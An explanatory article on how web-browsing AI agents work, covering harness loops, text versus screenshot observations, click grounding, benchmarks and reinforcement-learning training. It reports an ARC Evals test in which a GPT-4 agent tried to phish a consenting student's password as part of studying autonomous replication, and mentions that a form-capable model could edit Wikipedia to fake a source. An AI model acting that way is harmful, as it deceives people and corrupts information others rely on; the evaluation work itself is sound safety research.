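# Web-browsing AI agents: capability thresholds and the effect of vision models

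## What is a web agent, and what is a capability threshold?

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks on websites. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary words, such as to find a product or file an expense claim, and it opens pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it finishes or stops. A language model by itself only turns text (and, in newer models, images) into text. Developers turn it into a web agent by connecting it to a browser in a loop, where it receives a page, chooses an action and receives the resulting page.

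Programs normally exchange data with a website through a programming interface, which the site's owner has to build and maintain. Web agents don't need one, because they work on the same pages that people use. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) lists mundane uses for them: filling in repetitive forms, searching shops for the best price, and keeping several calendars synchronized.

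A capability threshold is a level of some ability below which an agent almost always fails at a class of tasks and above which it often succeeds. For web agents, the obvious candidate is the ability to process a page as an image, since many early agents could read pages only as text.

### The loop

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of several kinds of website and had language models perform tasks on them. Their instructions to the models include a small example, a search for restaurants on a map site, which shows how the loop works.

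1. The harness, which is the program around the model, reads the page from the browser and puts it in a form that the model can take in. Here that form is the accessibility tree, a compact text list of the page's elements that browsers build for screen readers. One line of it is `[164] textbox 'Search'`.
2. The harness sends the model this list, together with the user's instruction, the page's address and the previous action.
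3. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning and then one action, `type [164] [restaurants near ABC] [1]`. The number 164 picks out the search box, and the 1 at the end tells the harness to press Enter afterwards.
4. The harness carries out the action in the browser.
5. The page changes, the harness reads it again, and the cycle starts over.

The model does not operate the browser directly; the harness does. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". In its version of the loop, the harness sends the model screenshots, whereas Zhou and colleagues sent text. Google's *Computer use* describes the same arrangement.

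A run ends when the model issues a stop action, with an answer if the task calls for one, or when the harness stops it. Zhou and colleagues allowed 30 steps and ended a run early if the model repeated an action more than three times on the same page or produced three invalid actions in a row.

Some harnesses give the model more help than others. BrowserGym, the research toolkit that Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe, passes error messages back to the model. If an agent tries to click the "Google Search" button while a menu of suggestions covers it, the click fails, and the model receives the error text with the next page.

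### The loop in symbols

Researchers usually write all this down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under incomplete information. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, build it from six parts:

- S is the set of states that the browser and the website can be in. *WebOperator* (2025) divides a state into a persistent part, such as the data on the site's server and the browser's cookies, and a temporary part, such as the elements on the page, the scroll position and the open tabs.
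- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- O is the set of observations it could receive.
- P is the transition function. It gives the next state from the current state and the action: sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ), where t counts the steps.
- Ω is the observation function. It gives what the agent receives in a state: oₜ = Ω(sₜ).
- R is the reward function, which scores the run when it ends.

The model supplies the policy, π(aₜ | I, oₜ, hₜ), which is the probability that the agent picks action aₜ given its instructions I, the current observation oₜ and the history hₜ of earlier observations and actions.

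Papers differ in the details. Zhou and colleagues could treat P as deterministic because they hosted the websites themselves, whereas *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) makes it random, so the same click can lead to different pages. *TimeWarp* (2026) gives a reward only at the last step, 1 for success and 0 for failure. *AMBER* (2026) adds a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. It also gives the model's written reasoning its own symbol, since the reasoning affects the next action but doesn't change the page.

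"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the state, which causes trouble. A shop's page may show an "Add to Cart" button but not how many items the warehouse holds, and a page rarely records what the agent has already tried. Harnesses therefore pass along some history. When Enomoto and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its last four steps as well as the current page, the share of tasks it completed with a small reasoning budget rose from 28.5% to 39.4%. Stronger models gained only a few percentage points.

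### One button in three forms

A text agent receives the page only as text, either HTML (the code that makes up the page) or an accessibility tree. A screenshot agent receives an image and usually acts by screen coordinates. The website's state can be the same for both, so in the notation above they differ in Ω and usually in A.

Take a "Search" button. This made-up example uses BrowserGym's way of writing actions; BrowserGym gives every element on a page an identifier, here 171.

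| The agent receives | The button in that form | The action that presses it |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | `<button bid="171" type="submit">Search</button>` | `click("171")` |
| Accessibility tree | `[171] button 'Search'` | `click("171")` |
| Screenshot | A rectangle with the word "Search" on it, 80 pixels wide and 32 high, whose top left corner is at (600, 40) | `mouse_click(x=640, y=56)` |

Each form leaves something out. HTML has the most detail but is very long. In tests by Enomoto and colleagues with GPT-5.1, it came to about 57,000 tokens (word fragments) a step, against about 6,700 for the accessibility tree. The tree keeps roles and labels but drops most of the styling. A screenshot shows colours, pictures and which elements cover others, but nothing below the edge of the window. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Agent Are You?* that a screenshot agent may have to scroll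 before it can choose a button further down, while a text agent may have the same button in its list from the start. Some harnesses combine forms by drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot, so that the model can name a number instead of giving coordinates.

Grounding is the step from an intended action ("press Search") to the exact element or screen point. With identifiers, the model picks one item from a list, and the typical mistake is to name an item that isn't there. With coordinates, the model has to give a point inside the button. For the button in the table, a click at (a, b) works if 600 ≤ a < 680 and 40 ≤ b < 72, provided nothing covers the button. A sample program in OpenAI's current guide runs a check of this kind before allowing a click. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, Claude outputs a left-click action at (512, 742) and the developer's program performs it.

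Besides clicking, BrowserGym's list of actions includes typing, dragging, scrolling, opening and closing tabs, going to an address, writing to the user and declaring a task infeasible. Models can also write code to operate the browser. OpenAI now recommends this for its GPT-6 Astra model, which writes a short script that can contain a whole loop of clicks and conditions.

### Benchmarks and success rates

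A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of grading them. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks that the grader marks as fully completed, so a task that is 90% complete counts the same as one the agent never started. WebArena has 812 tasks. The best agent that Zhou and colleagues tested ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had a success rate of 14.41%, or 117 tasks.

A success rate depends on both the model and the harness, though people tend to attribute it to the model alone. Enomoto and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on WorkArena L1, a set of 330 office chores on a business platform. It completed 55.8% of them when given accessibility trees and 73.3% when given HTML with layout information. Step limits also matter. Enomoto and colleagues allowed 15 steps per task, while Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues had allowed 30 on the same benchmark.

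### Three things that people call a threshold

An interface barrier is a feature of a page that makes a task impossible for an agent lacking one ability, however good its other abilities are. Microsoft's Excel for the web is an example. According to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), Office for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas, an area of the page that holds only pixels, so a program can't read the spreadsheet's cells from the page source. Suppose a cell holds 200 in one file and 184 in another. These are two states, s and s′, but a text agent receives the same observation in both, so Ω(s) = Ω(s′). If the right action differs between them, no policy can do better than guess, however well the agent reasons, unless something earlier in the run revealed the number. If Ω delivers screenshots instead, the two states produce different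 observations.

Vision helped agents past some interface barriers, but it could not help when the agent lacked a needed action, such as dragging, or when the harness lacked some kind of access. For example, *The Current State of Browser Agents* (Wu and Marshall, 2025) describes a site that requires email verification when the agent cannot access the inbox.

A score line is a benchmark score that people choose to treat as a milestone, though crossing it doesn't mark any particular change in what an agent can do. The most common choice is human performance, which is 78.24% on WebArena. That figure comes from five computer science students who tried one task from each of 170 templates. Half of their failures came from misreading the instruction, giving an incomplete answer or not finishing the task, so the score partly measures how careful the students were.

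An agent can even cross a score line without improving at the skill the benchmark is meant to test. The research group Epoch AI examined OSWorld, which tests agents on operating a desktop computer, and found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and scripts. About 10% of the tasks have errors serious enough to make them invalid. Score lines bear on how far a grade can be trusted, when a benchmark stops being useful, and whether progress looks sudden.

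Another threshold is the reliability at which people would hand over the work. This depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which a success rate doesn't measure. During tests on live websites, Wu and Marshall's agents booked real restaurant tables, which the testers had to cancel. Under OpenAI's guide, the user takes over for the last step of changing a password, and the agent asks just before it deletes data, sends a message or confirms a payment. The agent can log in to a site the user named without asking again if the user's first instruction allowed it. The same agent can therefore be reliable enough for people to let it look up a price but not make a payment.

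In 2025, Wu and Marshall, whose company builds training environments for such agents, gave rough figures for the gap. On tasks that only gathered information, the best unattended agent completed about 80%, level with OpenAI's Operator under human supervision. When the test also included tasks that changed something on the site, the best unattended agent completed about two thirds overall, while supervised Operator stayed at 75 to 80%. They thought off-the-shelf agents were good enough for much information gathering but often not for filling in forms. The hand-over point is relevant to the failures that remain once an agent can see and click, and especially to whether the user finds out about them.

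Those figures are now out of date, especially WebArena's 14.41%. In late 2026, the best agents average 98% on Artificial Analysis' 52 office tasks in a browser, using only screenshots. Newer tests such as *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) include tasks that take an agent more than 250 steps on average.

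## What held back agents that could read a page only as text?

Most language-model web agents built between 2021 and 2023 received pages as text, and they did badly on ordinary websites. Only some of the failures happened because they couldn't see the page. Developers at the time complained mainly about how long web pages are. Other runs failed because the agent planned badly or met a security check, and a picture of the page would have helped little with either.

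### Toy pages

The earliest of these systems could process images. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues trained neural networks to do small jobs on web pages with keyboard and mouse actions, working mainly from the pixels on the screen. Their MiniWoB test used toy pages with tasks such as clicking a button or filling in a short form.

A year later, *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) compared that system with a network that read the page's HTML. The HTML reader did better on most tasks, although it learned from 10 demonstrations and the pixel system learned from about 200. The systems also differed in other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to text alone. Still, a program that reads HTML gets the word "Submit" directly, while one that reads pixels first has to learn what the letters look like.

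Toy pages are also much shorter than real ones. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,350 tasks from 137 real websites and compared them with earlier tests. The real pages had 1,135 elements on average, compared with 28 in MiniWoB++, an extended version of MiniWoB. The real tasks also took about twice as many actions (7.3 against 3.6), and their instructions gave only the goal, while the toy tasks' instructions spelled out the steps.

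### A browser for reading

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text browser that left out most of what makes real websites hard. The model could search Bing, follow a numbered link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, save a quotation and stop. The browser reduced each page to its main text and replaced each picture with the description that the site's author had attached to it, or with "[Image]" if there was none. At each step, the model's only record of what it had already done was a written summary.

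WebGPT's training data included about 6,000 demonstrations by people. For each question, the best version wrote 64 answers, and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked one. Human judges preferred the chosen answer to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time. The demonstrators had used the same text browser, so the figure doesn't show how WebGPT compares with people using an ordinary one. But it suggests that a model can look things up in written pages from their text alone.

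WebGPT was deliberately prevented from filling in forms because, as Nakano and colleagues pointed out, a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. The restriction made the system safer, but it also meant WebGPT never had to handle date pickers, shopping carts or checkout pages.

### Pages that don't fit

In June 2021 the programmer Sharif Shameem connected GPT-3 to the Chrome browser and told it to buy AirPods. Shameem (2021) explained that even a simplified page was far too long for one prompt, so the program split the page into chunks. GPT-3 proposed an action for each chunk in a separate prompt, then chose among the proposals in a further prompt, "sort of like a tournament bracket". The agent reached the product page but then got sidetracked by Walmart's privacy policy.

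Shameem said that the time per action grew only with the logarithm of the page's length, which is right if the prompts in each round run at the same time. If a page has 125 chunks and each later prompt compares five proposals, three rounds after the first are enough (125 to 25, to 5, to 1). But the first round still needs 125 prompts, all of which must be paid for, and none of them contains the whole page.

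Nat Friedman's open-source program natbot, released in September 2022, fit pages into GPT-3's prompt by leaving out more of their content. It opens a browser and passes a text version of the page to GPT-3 (Willison, 2022). Friedman (2022) called the results "quite flakey" and said the hardest part was turning the page into something GPT-3 could read in a single prompt. The improvements wanted in the *natbot* repository also included better conversion of pages into text and support for several tabs.

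LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models, keeps a copy of natbot's page-reading code, which makes it possible to see exactly what the model missed:

- The code lists only elements that are at least partly within the visible area, as it calculates it.
- It skips SVG drawings, a common format for icons, and iframes, which are pages embedded in other pages.
- It drops a button that has neither text nor a label.
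- A canvas normally produces no entry at all.
- When the model chooses an element, the code clicks at its centre without checking whether something else covers it.

Some of these gaps come from working with text, but others come from the need to keep the text short, which made these agents miss more of the page than they had to. For example, natbot could have included the words inside an iframe, since they are ordinary text.

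Enomoto and colleagues report that pages in WorkArena, a benchmark of office chores, run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens of HTML. That was more than early language models could take in.

### How MindAct chooses an element

Deng and colleagues built an agent called MindAct to deal with this. It uses a small, cheap model to throw away most of the page before a large model chooses what to do. One action goes like this:

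1. Simple rules remove elements that are invisible or carry little meaning. This cuts the average page from 1,135 elements to 580. In the training data, the element that the agent needed survived 94.7% of the time.
2. A small language model with 86 million parameters scores each remaining element. It reads the task, the earlier actions and a description of the element, which includes its text, its attributes and its neighbours in the page's code. It learned to do this from examples, with the correct element as the positive case and random others as negative ones. The 50 elements with the highest scores go through.
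3. A large model receives the candidates in groups of five, with the relevant snippets of the page and a sixth option, "None". It picks an option and names the operation: click, type some text, or select from a menu.
4. The winners form new groups, and the process repeats until one element is left or the model has answered "None" for every group.

With 50 candidates, the first round has ten groups. If each produces a winner, the second round has two groups and the third has one. A single click can therefore take 13 calls to the large model.

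The multiple-choice format greatly improved accuracy. Deng and colleagues tested one version of Flan-T5, a Google language model, on websites it had trained on. It got 17.5% of steps right when it had to write out the target element itself and 41.0% when it chose from a list. The largest version reached 52.0% on those websites and 38.9% on websites it hadn't seen.

That largest version completed only about 5% of whole tasks. GPT-4, which Deng and colleagues did not train for the job, completed one task out of 50 (2%) in each setting. Every step had to match a recorded demonstration, so an agent that took a different but valid route failed. Even allowing for this strict grading, the agents were far from useful.

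The filter was responsible for part of this. On familiar websites, the small model included the right element in its top 50 at 88.9% of steps. An average task takes about seven steps, so if the misses are independent, the chance of including the right element every time is 0.889⁷, or 44%. Even a perfect large model would then fail more than half of the tasks, because the right element would be missing from its list for at least one step. On unfamiliar websites, the chance is 0.853⁷, or 33%. GPT-4 was given only ten candidates per step to save money, so its highest possible success rate must have been lower.

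Other errors had nothing to do with the filter. GPT-3.5 chose the right element only about 20% of the time, partly because it kept answering "None" on the grounds that the task could not be finished on the current page. That was often true, since most tasks take several pages, but it should still have taken the next step. Agents did about as well on websites in new subject areas as on new websites in familiar ones, so Deng and colleagues concluded that differences in site design caused most of the trouble. The models could often work out a reasonable step but not which element to click on an unfamiliar page.

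Filtering has since become much less appealing. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) found that MindAct's candidate filter significantly lowered the performance of a later agent. Some current models accept a million tokens. The strongest models that Enomoto and colleagues tested did better with full HTML than with a shortened page, although most of the weaker ones did worse. For the best models, the main drawback of long pages is now cost.

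Deng and colleagues acknowledged that MindAct used no images and processed each page on its own, so it had no direct way to tell that a menu had just appeared. They had saved full copies of the pages so that others could add images, as the later system SeeAct did. The people who recorded the tasks also closed pop-ups and solved CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) before they started, but an agent on the live web would have had to handle those too.

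### ARC Evals' agents on the live web

That same year, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, now the organisation METR, wanted to know how close language models were to surviving on their own by earning money, renting computers and copying themselves. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested four agents on 12 tasks. Three ran on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Three of the four could pass browsing jobs to a helper with a text browser, which the team had built from natbot, and the other had only a command line.

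The team made the browser's page reader much better while trying it on four jobs: listing the BBC's ten most-read articles, buying a domain name, buying something on Amazon and logging in to Gmail. The BBC job was also one of the 12 test tasks, so success on it is weak evidence that the agents could handle unfamiliar websites. Overall, the agents completed only the easiest tasks.

The fullest account is of a GPT-4 agent that had to obtain a student's university password with a fake email. The student had agreed, and the team kept the emails from reaching anyone else. The run took more than a hundred actions. The agent first researched someone else with the same name because its instructions to a helper left out the university. It then summarized the HTML of the university's login page and built an unconvincing imitation from the summary. Finally, it tried to sign up for web hosting with an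 invented email address, although it had a real one. It filled in the first company's form but gave up at a security check, and at the second company it got stuck repeatedly clicking the wrong element.

Of these failures, only the bad imitation clearly has to do with sight, since the agent could not see the two pages to compare them. The mix-up over the name and the invented address were planning errors. The loop is harder to classify because Kinniment and colleagues don't say whether the right element was missing from the agent's list or the model overlooked it. Loops were common. The developer of BrowseGPT, a browser extension that ran on GPT-3, warned users that it would sometimes get stuck in one or "click on the wrong thing".

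Some problems came from the browser itself. In one run, it listed elements outside the visible window, and typing worked only after a team member scrolled the page by hand. In another, the agent met a CAPTCHA and a team member ended the browsing session. The agent tried other approaches but still failed. One of the 12 tasks was to count the dogs in an image file. A text-only agent cannot view the image, so the team expected it to find image-recognition software or ask a person.

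Kinniment and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions about the future from these results. They were confident that the browser could be far better. The released version of GPT-4 also completed three more tasks than an earlier version, which they thought might be due to extra training not aimed at such tasks. They noted that performance can rise continuously or abruptly depending on how one measures it, and they knew of no evidence that results on tests like theirs improve continuously as developers train larger models. With 12 tasks and three possible grades (complete, partly complete, not complete), their own study could not have provided any. Web agents have improved a great deal in the three years since, so the caution was sensible.

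### What could remove each barrier

Letting the agent see the page is the obvious fix for three of the seven barriers below. "Longer context" means the model can take in more text at once.

| Barrier | What happens to a text agent | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Page length | The page doesn't fit in the prompt, or the harness cuts out something the agent needs | Longer context. Sight helps too, but a screenshot covers only one window at a time |
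| Unlabelled icons | A magnifying glass with no label becomes a nameless entry or disappears | Sight, or a label from the website's owner |
| Canvas-drawn content | The words and numbers on the canvas are missing from the page's text | Sight, or a text version from the website's owner |
| Layout and overlap | The list includes a button but not the fact that a pop-up covers it | Sight. Longer context helps in part, because it leaves room for layout data |
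| Changing page state | A menu opens or a total changes, and the agent doesn't notice | Longer context, to hold earlier pages, and better planning |
| Logins and bot checks | The website asks for an account or a CAPTCHA, or blocks the agent | Only the website's owner can lift a block. The user can supply a login |
| Faults in the browsing tool | The agent chooses correctly and the action fails anyway | None of these. The harness's developers have to fix it |

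HTML can describe some of what a person would see, so the entry on layout is less clear-cut than it looks. In the tests by Enomoto and colleagues, the HTML included the order in which elements lie on top of each other. With HTML, every model they examined made fewer clicks that landed on a covering element than with the accessibility tree, which lacks this information. They suspect that the stronger models used the stacking order to avoid such clicks.

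A screenshot records a single moment, so it does little to help an agent track how a page changes. The history of earlier pages that a harness passes to the model helps more, and it can be short. When Enomoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the full text of its last nine pages, the input averaged about 39,000 tokens a step. Passing only the changes from one page to the next cut that to about 14,000, and the model completed 58.8% of tasks either way.

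Technical progress helps agents less with bot checks than with other barriers. One person who tried natbot on Walmart's website reported, in a reply to Friedman, that the site blocked it after about five seconds. Better vision might help an agent solve a picture puzzle, but a website can also block automated visitors outright, regardless of what they can read.

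## How does a model act on a page it sees as a picture?

An agent needs vision to handle unlabelled icons, canvas-drawn content and overlapping elements. But it also has to click, and a picture of the page doesn't include a list of elements to choose from. In early 2024, the best vision models could often describe the right button but still fail to locate it in the picture.

### What a model gets from a screenshot

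A vision model cuts an image into small square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, which it processes along with the words of the instruction. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) gives a patch width of 28 pixels for UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens. At that size, an image of 1280 by 720 pixels makes about 1,200 patches (46 across and 26 down), and a checkbox 8 pixels wide takes up about a twelfth of one patch.

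A screenshot of a web page takes fewer tokens than its HTML. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle rental page with 423 elements, where the HTML takes 186,490 tokens and the screenshot takes 1,445.

A page seen as a picture can lose detail, because every model has a limit on image size. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), Claude 4.6 models accept images of up to 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. For Claude Opus 4.7, the limits are 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 3.75 million in total. Anthropic's servers shrink larger images before the model receives them.

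Earlier limits on image size were much tighter. SeeClick, a screenshot agent from January 2024, works on images of 448 by 448 pixels. If a harness resizes a 1920 by 1080 screen to fit that square, a letter 14 pixels tall ends up about 6 pixels tall and less than a quarter of its original width. Menu labels may become unreadable, even though a photograph of a dog is still recognizable.

Early vision models read web pages badly. Zheng and colleagues compared Flan-T5, a text model, with BLIP-2, which combines Flan-T5 with an image reader. After similar training, BLIP-2 got 47.0% of steps right on familiar websites and Flan-T5 got 53.5%. The researchers suspected that the image reader missed small details or didn't suit web pages, though some of the training screenshots may have been faulty. Without special training, the open model LLaVA-1.5 got 8.1% in the same setting and Google's Gemini Pro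 Vision got 19.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, got 40.2%.

### SeeAct: from a description to a click

Zheng and colleagues built their agent, SeeAct, around GPT-4V. At each step the model receives the screenshot, the task and a list of its earlier actions. The prompt contains instructions to identify the page, check what the last action did, and decide what to do next. The model then describes its next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button.

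A browser can't carry out a description, so something has to find the element. Zheng and colleagues tried three automatic methods:

- Matching by attributes: GPT-4V writes down the element's type and the exact text on it ("BUTTON", "Find Your Truck"), and a program searches the page's code for a match. This fails when the element has no text, or when the text belongs to a neighbouring element.
- Choosing from a text list: MindAct's small filter model picks the 50 likeliest elements, and GPT-4V receives them as HTML snippets in groups of 17 and chooses one. Pages often contain several buttons with identical code, such as a row of "Schedule" buttons, and the model tends to take the first.
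- Numbered marks: the harness draws a red box around each candidate on the screenshot, with a number at its bottom left corner, and GPT-4V answers with a number. This should help with the identical buttons, since they are in different places.

For comparison, a person read GPT-4V's description and picked the element it referred to, a method Zheng and colleagues call oracle grounding. The percentages below are the share of steps that matched Mind2Web's recorded demonstrations. Each column covers 30 tasks.

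| Who or what finds the element | New tasks on familiar websites | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by attributes | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Numbered marks | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Choosing from a text list | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| A person | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

The best automatic method fell 20 to 32 percentage points short of the person. It also relied least on the picture to find the element, since GPT-4V looked at the screenshot but chose the element from the HTML. Text-only GPT-4 got 27 to 32% of steps right on the same tasks.

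Zheng and colleagues concluded that grounding was the major bottleneck. The descriptions were the same kind of output in every row, and a person could turn most of them into correct steps, so GPT-4V must usually have described the right action. The team also examined 100 cases where numbered marks failed after a correct description. In 54, the element had no mark and GPT-4V made up a number instead of answering "NA". In the other 46, it found the right box but linked it to the wrong label, often a neighbour's.

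This is good evidence that GPT-4V was poor at locating things, but the gap has other causes too. An element could lack a mark because it was in another group of candidates or because the filter had dropped it. If the filter had dropped it, better vision would not have helped. A person may also understand a vague description that a program can't use.

Grounding looks like a less dominant problem in the test on live websites. Out of 90 tasks, SeeAct completed 34 (37.8%) when it chose from the text list and 46 (51.1%) when a person did the grounding. The text-only GPT-4 agent completed 13.3%. Since 44 tasks still failed with a person's help, which added only 12 successes, bad plans and other problems must have caused more failures than grounding did. Grounding mattered most on long tasks, where one wrong click could spoil the later steps.

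A model can also output a point on the image instead of choosing a page element. SeeAct didn't do this, but Zheng and colleagues tested CogAgent, which had some training in this, and it got only 13 to 18% of steps right. That figure reflects planning as well as pointing. Even so, predicting coordinates looked like the weakest option in early 2024. It has since become the usual method for screenshot agents.

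### Teaching a model to point

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured the weakness directly in *SeeClick*. Their ScreenSpot test contains more than 600 screenshots from phones, computers and websites, with over 1,200 instructions such as "View the new album of Jony J". The model answers with a point on the screenshot, which counts as correct if it falls inside the target's box. GPT-4V was right 16.2% of the time overall and about 9% on web pages.

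Cheng and colleagues suspected that models had had too little practice. A browser computes the position of every element when it draws a page, so the team could generate both questions and answers from the page's code. They collected about 300,000 web pages and took two kinds of element from each: those with visible text, and those with a "title", the description that pops up when the mouse rests on them. The second kind gave the model labelled icons to learn from. The model practised finding the point that matched a description and giving the text at a point. The full training set, which included phone screens and ordinary pictures, had about a million examples.

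Some earlier systems added 1,000 special tokens to a model's vocabulary to represent positions. SeeClick writes coordinates as ordinary text, for example "click (0.49, 0.40)", where the numbers are fractions of the screen's width and height. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that is the point (941, 432). With two decimal places, neighbouring horizontal positions on such a screen are about 19 pixels apart, so rounding alone can put the click almost 10 pixels off.

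Cheng and colleagues built SeeClick by training a model that scored 5.2% on ScreenSpot, and the training raised its score to 53.4%. On web pages, SeeClick found 55.7% of text targets but only 32.5% of icons and similar controls. It used HTML only during training, so it needed just a screenshot at run time.

Models have improved a lot since then. *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) reported 89.2% on the original ScreenSpot for a model trained on several web skills. Researchers have moved on to ScreenSpot-Pro, which has screenshots of up to 5120 by 2880 pixels and smaller, more crowded targets (*GUI-Libra*, 2026). *GUI-Actor* (2025) treats results on ScreenSpot-Pro as a practical estimate of how well grounding carries over to unfamiliar software, because the benchmark's industrial programs look little like most training data.

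### From pointing to operating a computer

SeeClick showed that training could fix much of the pointing problem. The commercial systems that followed combined pointing with general reasoning. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a desktop from screenshots. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that the company trained the model to count how many pixels the cursor had to move, and calls this skill critical. The training covered only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. Anthropic was surprised at how quickly the model learned to use other software.

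That model could not yet drag or zoom, and because it received separate screenshots, it could miss a notification that appeared briefly between them. Anthropic's current tool includes dragging, zooming and 15 other actions, but the model still works from screenshots.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind Operator, the company's first public web agent. OpenAI combined GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and strengthens what works. According to OpenAI, the model reasons in writing between screenshots and can recover from errors.

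In January 2025, ByteDance released UI-TARS, a model that used a similar approach and that anyone could download. Han describes it as trained end to end, meaning that one model takes a screenshot and produces a written thought and an action with coordinates, without SeeAct's separate filter and matching step.

In *WebSight*, Bhathal and Gupta (2025) adapted a version of UI-TARS with 7 billion parameters, which often answered in Chinese, by training it on about 23,000 web screenshots. The training took about six hours on two graphics processors. The resulting model got 58.8% right on Showdown Clicks, a collection of clicks that people had made on Mac computers, compared with 64.3% for a later version of OpenAI's agent. GPT-4o, without any such training, got 5.2%, so general intelligence is evidently not enough to click accurately.

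Bhathal and Gupta also used their model inside a larger agent, which failed 16 of 50 tasks on live websites. In 15 of those failures, the agent looped until time ran out. They attributed 12 of the loops to the planning and reasoning parts and 3 to the clicking part. The sample is small, but it suggests that once a model can locate what to click, most of the remaining failures come from errors in deciding what to do.

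### Learning from whole runs

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to notice that a click did nothing, or to remember a price from an earlier page, because the agent practises complete tasks. Practice at pointing to items on a page doesn't teach these skills.

Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), in *WebGym*, collected 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which could already give coordinates well. One round of training goes like this:

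1. The agent attempts many tasks on the live web, clicking by coordinates. At each step it also updates a written memory, since sending all the earlier screenshots would be impractical.
2. A judge model, GPT-4o, checks each run against a list of criteria for the task. The reward R is 1 if the run meets every criterion and 0 otherwise.
3. Training adjusts the model to increase the average of R × Σₜ log π(aₜ | I, o₀, …, oₜ). As before, π is the probability of the chosen action, here given all the pages so far.

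Since R is 0 for a failed run, the model learns only from successful runs. Every action in those runs becomes more likely, including useless ones such as clicking repeatedly on something that doesn't respond. Bai and colleagues therefore left out any step that didn't change the screenshot.

The model's success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 tasks from websites it had never practised on. In an earlier set of runs, training on all of the subject areas instead of half raised the score from 31.0% to 34.5%. A tighter step limit raised the score from 38.2% to 42.9%, perhaps because it cut out runs that succeeded only after many unnecessary steps. These figures are the highest that each training run reached on the test tasks, so they probably overstate performance slightly.

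An agent based on GPT-4o scored 27.1%, and one based on GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 tasks. Bai and colleagues gave both models numbered marks because, they said, the models couldn't output coordinates accurately. Both also ran with a prompt written for Qwen3-VL, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they could do in a harness built for them.

Guo and colleagues first trained their model on three separate skills: predicting what an action will do to a page, choosing the action, and locating the target. The locating data has about a million examples, while one of the sets for choosing actions has a few thousand. To keep the large set from dominating training, they count a set of n examples as E = (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β), with β just below 1, and weight each example by 1/E. If β is 0.9999, a million examples count as 10,000 and 3,000 count as about 2,600, so each example from the small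 set has roughly four times the weight of one from the large set.

They then applied reinforcement learning on live websites, with feedback on individual steps and on the final result. The agent gets a small penalty if its action fails to run, and none if the page address changes or the click lands on something clickable. Otherwise, it gets a penalty if the screen stays exactly the same, and if the screen changes, a vision model judges whether the change was progress. This teaches the agent not to click on empty space, but a click on the wrong button also escapes the penalty, so training relies on a judge of the whole run to teach the agent which button to press.

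On WebArena, this reinforcement learning raised the score of a model with 32 billion parameters from 27.4% to 38.1% when the agent had five attempts per task. With one attempt, the gain was about 8 percentage points. Guo and colleagues trained the model on the benchmark's own instructions, though not its answers. Their best-known result, 71.6%, used a different setup. Google's Gemini 3 Pro planned and checked the work, with written tips for each website, and a model trained only on the three skills picked where on the page to act.

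Live websites are hard to train agents on because they change, and some block automated visitors. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) stores websites' responses and replays them so that an agent can practise on the same page repeatedly. It also uses language models to write new sites modelled on real ones. With these methods, the team scaled reinforcement learning to thousands of environments.

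### Mapping the click back to the screen

A model that points well can still miss if the harness gets the arithmetic wrong. Suppose the screen is 2560 by 1440 pixels and the harness halves the screenshot to 1280 by 720, the size that Anthropic recommends as a starting point for its 4.6 models. The harness must multiply the model's answer by the ratio of the two sizes:

- screen x = image x × (2560 / 1280)
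- screen y = image y × (1440 / 720)

If the model outputs (412, 233), the harness doubles both coordinates and clicks at (824, 466). Without the doubling, it would click at (412, 233) on the real screen, hundreds of pixels from the target.

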